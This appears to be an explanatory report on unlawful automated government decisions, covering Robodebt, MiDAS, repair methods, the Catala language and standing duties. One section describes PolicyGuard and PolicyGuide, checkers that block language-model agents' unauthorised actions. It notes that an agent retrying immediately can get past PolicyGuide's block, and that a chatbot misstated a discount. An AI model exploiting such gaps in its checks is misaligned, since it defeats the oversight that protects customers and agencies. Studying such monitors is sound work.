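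In a 2021 case known as *A*, the UK Supreme Court held that a policy is unlawful in itself only if it cannot operate lawfully, or if its own requirements will clearly lead to unlawful treatment in a material and identifiable number of cases. The Court did not want judges to calculate whether a risk of unfairness was acceptable. This makes some automated errors much easier to challenge than others. The household rule in the US Medicaid systems would probably be unlawful under this test, because the people it treats unlawfully are easy to identify. A score that gets 2% of cases wrong, with no identifiable pattern, would probably not be unlawful in itself, so each person affected would have to bring a separate claim.

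If a court finds one automated decision unlawful, thousands of earlier ones may have been unlawful too. Judges have said that they will enforce the law even if chaos follows, but Sales had difficulty finding a case where a court expected chaos and made the order anyway. He favours orders that do justice to the claimant while giving the agency time to repair a system that generally works. This is sensible if the fault affects a few cases, but harder to defend if the system will keep taking people's money during the repairs.

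### The position in late 2026

Lawmakers have so far mostly commissioned reviews. The Law Commission's *Fourteenth Programme of Law Reform* (2025) confirmed a project on automated decisions by public bodies in September 2025, more than four years after the Commission first suggested the subject. The project can recommend changes, but only Parliament can enact them. New Zealand's justice minister asked for a similar study in April 2026. The country has no overarching law, standards or guidance on the subject, according to the New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026). The review is in progress and aims to clarify how existing law applies.

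Few British systems have come before a judge. Public Law Project's *Public law litigation in the automated state* reports that the charity's register had recorded 55 government tools by 2025. The true number may be higher, since the register can include only tools the charity knows about. The paper warns that automated decision-making could develop unlawfully without more scrutiny from the courts.

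New British data protection rules on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026, and the regulator has consulted on draft guidance (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*). The rules allow organisations to make significant decisions without human involvement in more circumstances than before, provided that people can contest the result and ask for a person to intervene. They do not give public bodies any new power over benefits, visas or fines, so an agency that meets every data protection requirement still needs authority to decide from the statute it is applying.

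## What corrects a departure and keeps it corrected?

A court can rule that a decision was unlawful, but the program that made it may keep making others like it. The organisation has to stop the harm, repair its past decisions and prevent the fault from coming back. It can do one of these well and another badly. Australia's employment department, for example, stopped cancelling payments for persistent failures in July 2024 but waited 11 months to begin contacting the people affected.

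### Should the system or the policy give way?

Usually the program should change to match the policy, but sometimes the mistake is in the policy. *Règles, calcul et politique* (Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani, 2022) reports that a French ministerial order on housing benefits gave one amount as €459 instead of €59.47. A program that followed the order exactly would have reproduced this typing error. The government corrected the order in July 2022.

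In general, only the body with authority over a rule can change it. A legislature can amend a statute, a minister can amend regulations and an agency can rewrite its own manual. The US veterans' benefits agency could therefore delete its manual's rule about long explanations, but it could not remove the statutory duty to list the evidence. A new rule normally applies only to future decisions, so the agency still has to correct the old ones.

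The body with the legal power can have little practical control. In France, ministry officials write the detailed housing benefit rules and the family benefits agency, CNAF, runs the software. Merigoux and colleagues interviewed ten ministry officials and found that the ministry rewrites a rule if CNAF says it cannot implement it. CNAF's overseers have no access to its code and lack the expertise to inspect or reproduce it, so they can't easily tell whether a rule is impossible to implement or just inconvenient. The overseers also set targets for improving the system, but CNAF decides what those targets are.

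Rewriting an unworkable rule before launch is better than letting the program depart from it. But if nobody can challenge the agency's claim that a rule is unworkable, the limits of old software can end up determining people's benefits.

### When to stop

An agency often has to decide whether to pause a system before it knows whether the system is at fault. Let q be the probability that a type of decision is unlawful, H the harm from continuing if it is, and C the cost of pausing if it is not. Pausing is the better choice if:

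q × H > (1 − q) × C, or equivalently q > C / (C + H)

If the harm would be four times the cost of pausing, the agency should pause once the probability exceeds 20%. The harm from benefit penalties is often much larger than that cost, because a family that misses its rent may lose its home, while an agency that pauses loses a few weeks of savings. This supports the Ombudsman's view that draft legal advice was reason enough to stop the Australian cancellations.

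The agency should stop the harmful action, which may not require switching off the whole system. After the household error in Medicaid, the urgent step was for US states to stop removing people whose eligibility they could already confirm. Switching off automatic renewal would have meant that even more families had to return forms.

### Robodebt and MiDAS

Australia and Michigan repaired their mistakes in different ways. In November 2020 the Australian government agreed to repay A$751 million collected under Robodebt, plus A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation. It identified the debts from its own records, so most people did not have to apply for a refund, and it did not try to separate true debts from false ones. Michigan had staff decide the MiDAS cases again to make that distinction.

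| | Robodebt | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty decisions | 2015–2019 | 2013–2015 |
| First repair | About A$746 million refunded to about 381,000 people | About 44,000 fraud findings reversed by 2017 |
| Later payments | A$112 million in interest, then A$475 million in compensation | US$20 million settlement |
| Time from the first faulty decisions to the latest settlement | About 11 years | About 9 years |

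The later payments are hard to compare because the schemes differed so much in size. Split evenly, Michigan's settlement would come to about US$500 for each of the roughly 40,000 people MiDAS falsely accused, and Australia's A$475 million would come to about A$1,250 for each person who received a refund. Neither figure is what a typical person received. SBS News' *Government to pay further $475m to robodebt victims in class action settlement* mentions a 2020 payout of more than A$1.8 billion. That figure must include cancelled debts, because repayments and interest came to only A$863 million.

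The Robodebt case reopened because the royal commission uncovered information that the earlier settlement had not taken into account, as SBS News reports. The class action's lawyers appealed in September 2024 with new claims, and the government agreed to settle a year later. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court of Australia (2026) set aside four paragraphs of its 2021 orders so that the new settlement could replace the old one.

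The additional compensation was more than four times the interest people had received. The early settlement brought them some money sooner, but their lawyers had negotiated it without knowing what the departments knew. An agency that disclosed its legal advice at the start would make a fair settlement possible much earlier.

The new settlement could cost the government A$548.5 million, including up to A$60 million for administration and up to A$13.5 million for legal costs. After the court approved it, the company that funded the class action went to an appeals court over the payout (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*). The government also planned a law to exempt the compensation from tax and income tests (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*). Without an exemption, the compensation could reduce someone's current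 benefit.

### Automatic repair or waiting for claims

People had to register for the second settlement by 6 March 2026 or lose their right to compensation, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025). Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says the agency sent the notices by post, email, text message or its online inbox.

About 125,000 people registered, so the average payment will be A$3,800. Only a third as many people registered as received refunds, although the two groups may not match exactly. The employment department also got few replies when it asked people about their cancelled payments.

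In a hypothetical case, an agency has made 10,000 demands for A$1,000 each, of which 6,000 were wrong. A review costs A$100 and reaches the right answer 95% of the time. If the agency waits for claims, 35% of the people it wronged and 10% of the others apply.

| Method | Wronged people repaid | Wronged people left out | Others repaid | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund everyone | 6,000 | 0 | 4,000 | A$10.0 million |
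| Review every case | 5,700 | 300 | 200 | A$6.9 million |
| Wait for claims | 1,995 | 4,005 | 20 | A$2.3 million |

Waiting for people to file claims costs the agency little, mainly because two-thirds of the people it wronged get nothing. Refunding everyone is simplest if most decisions were wrong or if the agency never had the evidence to make them, as in Robodebt. Reviewing every case makes more sense if many decisions were right, but it requires good records, which Michigan's reviewers often lacked.

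Claims are more useful for losses that the agency's records do not show, such as late fees or illness. Without requiring an application, an agency can repay the losses its records prove, then invite people to claim the rest.

### Code that cites the law

To prevent a fault from returning, programmers need to know which rule each part of a program applies. Many don't, as the tangled code in Australia and the Netherlands shows. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) proposes a programming language in which each paragraph of law appears in the same document as the code that implements it. Lawyers and programmers write the document together.

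One difficulty is that statutes usually give the general rule first and the exceptions later, while programs often test for the exceptions first. US tax law, for example, exempts up to $250,000 of profit from the sale of a main home. A later paragraph raises the limit to $500,000 for some married couples who file together. In Catala, the programmer writes $250,000 beneath the first paragraph and $500,000 beneath the second, marked as an exception. The compiler, which turns the text into a working program, combines them:

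Limit = $500,000 if the exception applies, otherwise $250,000

If an eligible couple makes a profit of $400,000, none of it is taxable. A program without the exception would tax $150,000.

Catala also requires programmers to list the people, periods and other facts involved before they write any calculations, which makes the unit of decision explicit. In the tax exception, it is enough for one spouse to have owned the home, but both must have lived in it. A programmer who applied one test to "the household" would get one of these conditions wrong.

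Linking law and code lets auditors look for paragraphs of law without code, and for code without a paragraph, such as Colorado's question about beggars. They can also find code that has gone out of date. According to its *CLI reference*, catleg, a companion tool for French law, has one command that checks whether the articles in a Catala file have expired and another that shows how they differ from a reference version.

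If the Australian job-seeker system had worked this way, such a check in April 2022 would have flagged the code that cancelled payments, and staff could have compared that code with the new wording. But the department already knew about the amendment and believed it changed nothing, so someone on staff would still have had to realise that "may" required a decision by an officer.

Merigoux and colleagues proved that the main steps of the compiler preserve the meaning of the Catala code, which guards against one kind of execution failure. The lawyer and the programmer still have to check that the code states the law correctly.

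### Seven thousand lines for housing benefit

France pays about €18 billion a year in housing benefits to more than 5.5 million recipients. The rules include six calculation methods and many exceptions. CNAF had published the code of its main system, which dates from about 1997, but that code was unreadable to outsiders. The code of a newer system was secret. Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani therefore wrote their own version from the law.

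The researchers turned 106 pages of legislation and regulations into 7,000 lines of code. A lawyer and a programmer worked together for 50 hours, and legal research and other programming took another 120. They put the total at one and a half to two months' work for one person. That is little work for a benefit of this size, but it covers only the calculation, not the databases, letters and payments.

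Comparing the rules with the forms claimants fill in revealed some choices made by CNAF's programmers. One form asked for a child's date of conception, which is medical information, probably because it made a calculation easier. Another choice simplified the description of a person's family situation, which could confuse them. In one borderline case the program favoured the claimant, possibly without anyone noticing. *Rules, Computation and Politics*, a paper on the same project, classifies such choices as imprecision, simplification or making a choice invisible.

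The researchers could not calculate an error rate because they could not run CNAF's system alongside theirs. But while writing their program, they found mistakes in the published rules, including the €459 figure and a missing table. Catala's creators had earlier found a bug in the official implementation of French family benefits.

Merigoux, who leads the Catala project, notes in *Experience report* (2023) that few researchers had tried to replicate a system already in use by a public agency. By March 2026 there had been two proofs of concept, with CNAF and the French tax authority (Université Paris-Saclay, *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award*, 2026). Inria's project page for *catala* still describes the compiler as unstable. No one has yet shown that an agency using Catala makes fewer wrong decisions.

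Catala is meant for law that leaves little to human judgement, such as taxes and family benefits. Grimmelmann (2022), in *Programming Languages and Law*, argues that programming languages suit rules better than vague standards. He describes another language, s(LAW), that represents discretion by producing a separate answer for each way of resolving the open question. An agency could use such a program to identify cases that need a person, for example by sending a case to an officer when the program returns both "cancel" and "do not cancel". No programming language can ensure that the officer then weighs the case properly.

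### Checking an agent before it acts

Software can check a language-model agent's actions before they take effect, even though the agent has no line of code for each rule. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) places a second language model between the agent and its tools. The agent can look up records freely. If it tries to change one, for example by cancelling a booking, the second model reads the conversation, the policy and a list of requirements for that action. It marks each requirement as met or not met, then either allows the action, or blocks it and tells the agent what is missing.

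The checker needs the conversation because the same action can be right or wrong depending on what came before. Suppose an agent submits identical booking requests, and the customer has confirmed the details in 70% of cases. A checker that receives only the request must either approve them all and be wrong 30% of the time, or block them all and be wrong 70% of the time. Kang and colleagues found that 29 of the 43 requirements in the τ²-bench airline policy depend on the conversation or on earlier lookups. When they hid the dialogue from one version of the checker, the agent failed every run of the tasks that required changing a record.

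The main test used the 50 airline tasks and counted a task as a success only if the agent passed it on all four attempts. All three agents used models that their makers have since replaced.

| Agent | All tasks, without and with PolicyGuard | Tasks requiring refusal | Tasks requiring action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% → 58% | 75% → 100% | 19% → 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% → 78% | 96% → 100% | 50% → 58% |
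| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% → 60% | 75% → 100% | 23% → 23% |

The three agents gained 12, 6 and 12 percentage points, or six, three and six tasks. The gains came mostly from refusing forbidden requests, and two of the agents got no better at completing permitted ones. The combined results are good evidence of an improvement, but the evidence for some individual agents is weaker. With GPT-5.4, PolicyGuard gained only one task out of 114 in retail and one out of 114 in telecom.

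A simpler checker, which tested requests with fixed code, blocked so many legitimate actions that it lowered the scores of two of the three agents. Asking GPT-5.4 to check its own actions with the same policy and list raised its airline score by 4 points, while the separate checker raised it by 12.

PolicyGuard does not check promises that an agent makes in conversation without using a tool. A checker of this kind would have missed the Air Canada chatbot's mistake, because the chatbot cost the airline money just by describing a discount.

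It also acts too late if the agent has already skipped an earlier step. In *POLICYGUIDE*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) used a language model to turn each policy into a workflow, a map of the required steps and the branches between them. Before the agent answers each message, a checker determines how far each request has progressed and gives the agent its next step.

With GPT-5.4, the average success rate over four attempts rose from 42% to 62% across the airline, retail and telecom tests. Most of the increase came from telecom, which rose from 19% to 61% because its troubleshooting rules require steps in a fixed order. Retail hardly changed. In the airline test, PolicyGuide did better than PolicyGuard overall but worse on requests that the agent should have refused, where PolicyGuide scored 92% and PolicyGuard scored 100%.

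Kang and colleagues also measured something close to a process gap. Two of them wrote out the steps that the telecom policy requires, then checked 160 runs from each system against those steps. Without a guide, 65% of the runs with the right result had skipped or misordered at least one step, compared with 37% with PolicyGuide. The two sets of successful runs differ, so part of the drop may reflect which tasks each system completed.

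PolicyGuide blocks an unauthorised change once, then switches the block off until the customer's next message, so an agent that immediately tries again can make the change. An agency would want a stricter block for an action that stops someone's income.

PolicyGuard and PolicyGuide both enforce the written policy, including its mistakes. If the document still had "must" after Parliament changed the word to "may", PolicyGuard would approve each cancellation and PolicyGuide would steer the agent towards cancelling. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their workflows may reproduce errors in the source policy or add restrictions that aren't in it. PolicyBank can learn that a written rule is wrong, but only from someone who knows the correct rule.

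### Standing duties

Governments have also tried to prevent departures by giving agencies permanent duties. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal departments since 2019. It requires them to complete an impact assessment before launching a system, consult their lawyers from the concept stage, and regularly check whether the system's results comply with the law. At the two highest impact levels, a person must make the final decision.

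Australia's royal commission into Robodebt recommended a similar legal framework, with a body to audit automated decisions. It also recommended that agencies make their business rules available to independent experts, which would have helped with most of the Australian failures.

The EU's AI Act treats many systems that decide on public benefits, jobs or asylum as high-risk. Its requirements for these systems include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. US federal agencies follow a 2025 White House memorandum, M-25-21, on "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people.

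| Rules | Do they cover fixed-rule programs? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | Yes | In force |
| Australia's framework | Meant to | Still planned |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Not if people wrote all the rules | Original start date of August 2026; the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as December 2027 |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Not if people wrote all the rules | In force; replaced a 2024 memorandum |

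The second column matters because many of the best-documented failures came from fixed-rule programs. A European agency could build a system like Robodebt without being subject to the AI Act's high-risk duties, although other laws would still apply. The US memorandum also covers only federal agencies, so it would not have applied to MiDAS, a state system, even if MiDAS had used a learned model.

*Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) compares the two US memoranda. Both require impact assessments, testing before launch and human oversight. The newer one dropped the right to opt out and replaced continuous monitoring with periodic reassessment at intervals each agency chooses. It requires a reviewer who did not help develop the system, but that person can work for the same agency. Such a reviewer might catch a programmer's error and still share the agency's mistaken reading of the law,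 as the Australian reviewers did.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would create "an unacceptable impediment" to the agency's work. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, had not disclosed how many waivers it had granted. Small pilot projects are exempt from the full requirements.

No study appears to have measured whether any of these duties reduces departures. The available evidence covers only whether agencies carry out the duties. A 2023 study of earlier US rules, cited by Langevin, could verify fewer than 40% of the required actions and found that nearly half of agencies had not published a required list of their AI systems. Even full compliance would not show that the duties reduce departures, because an agency can publish a thorough assessment of a program that misstates the law.

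Canada could test whether stricter duties reduce departures from the law. Its questionnaire gives each system a score, and the duties become stricter when the score crosses a threshold. Auditors could take systems just above and just below a threshold, draw a random sample of decisions from each and check them against the law. If the stricter duties work, the systems just above the threshold should have fewer departures. The comparison would be reliable only if there were enough systems near the threshold and departments had not adjusted their answers to stay below it.
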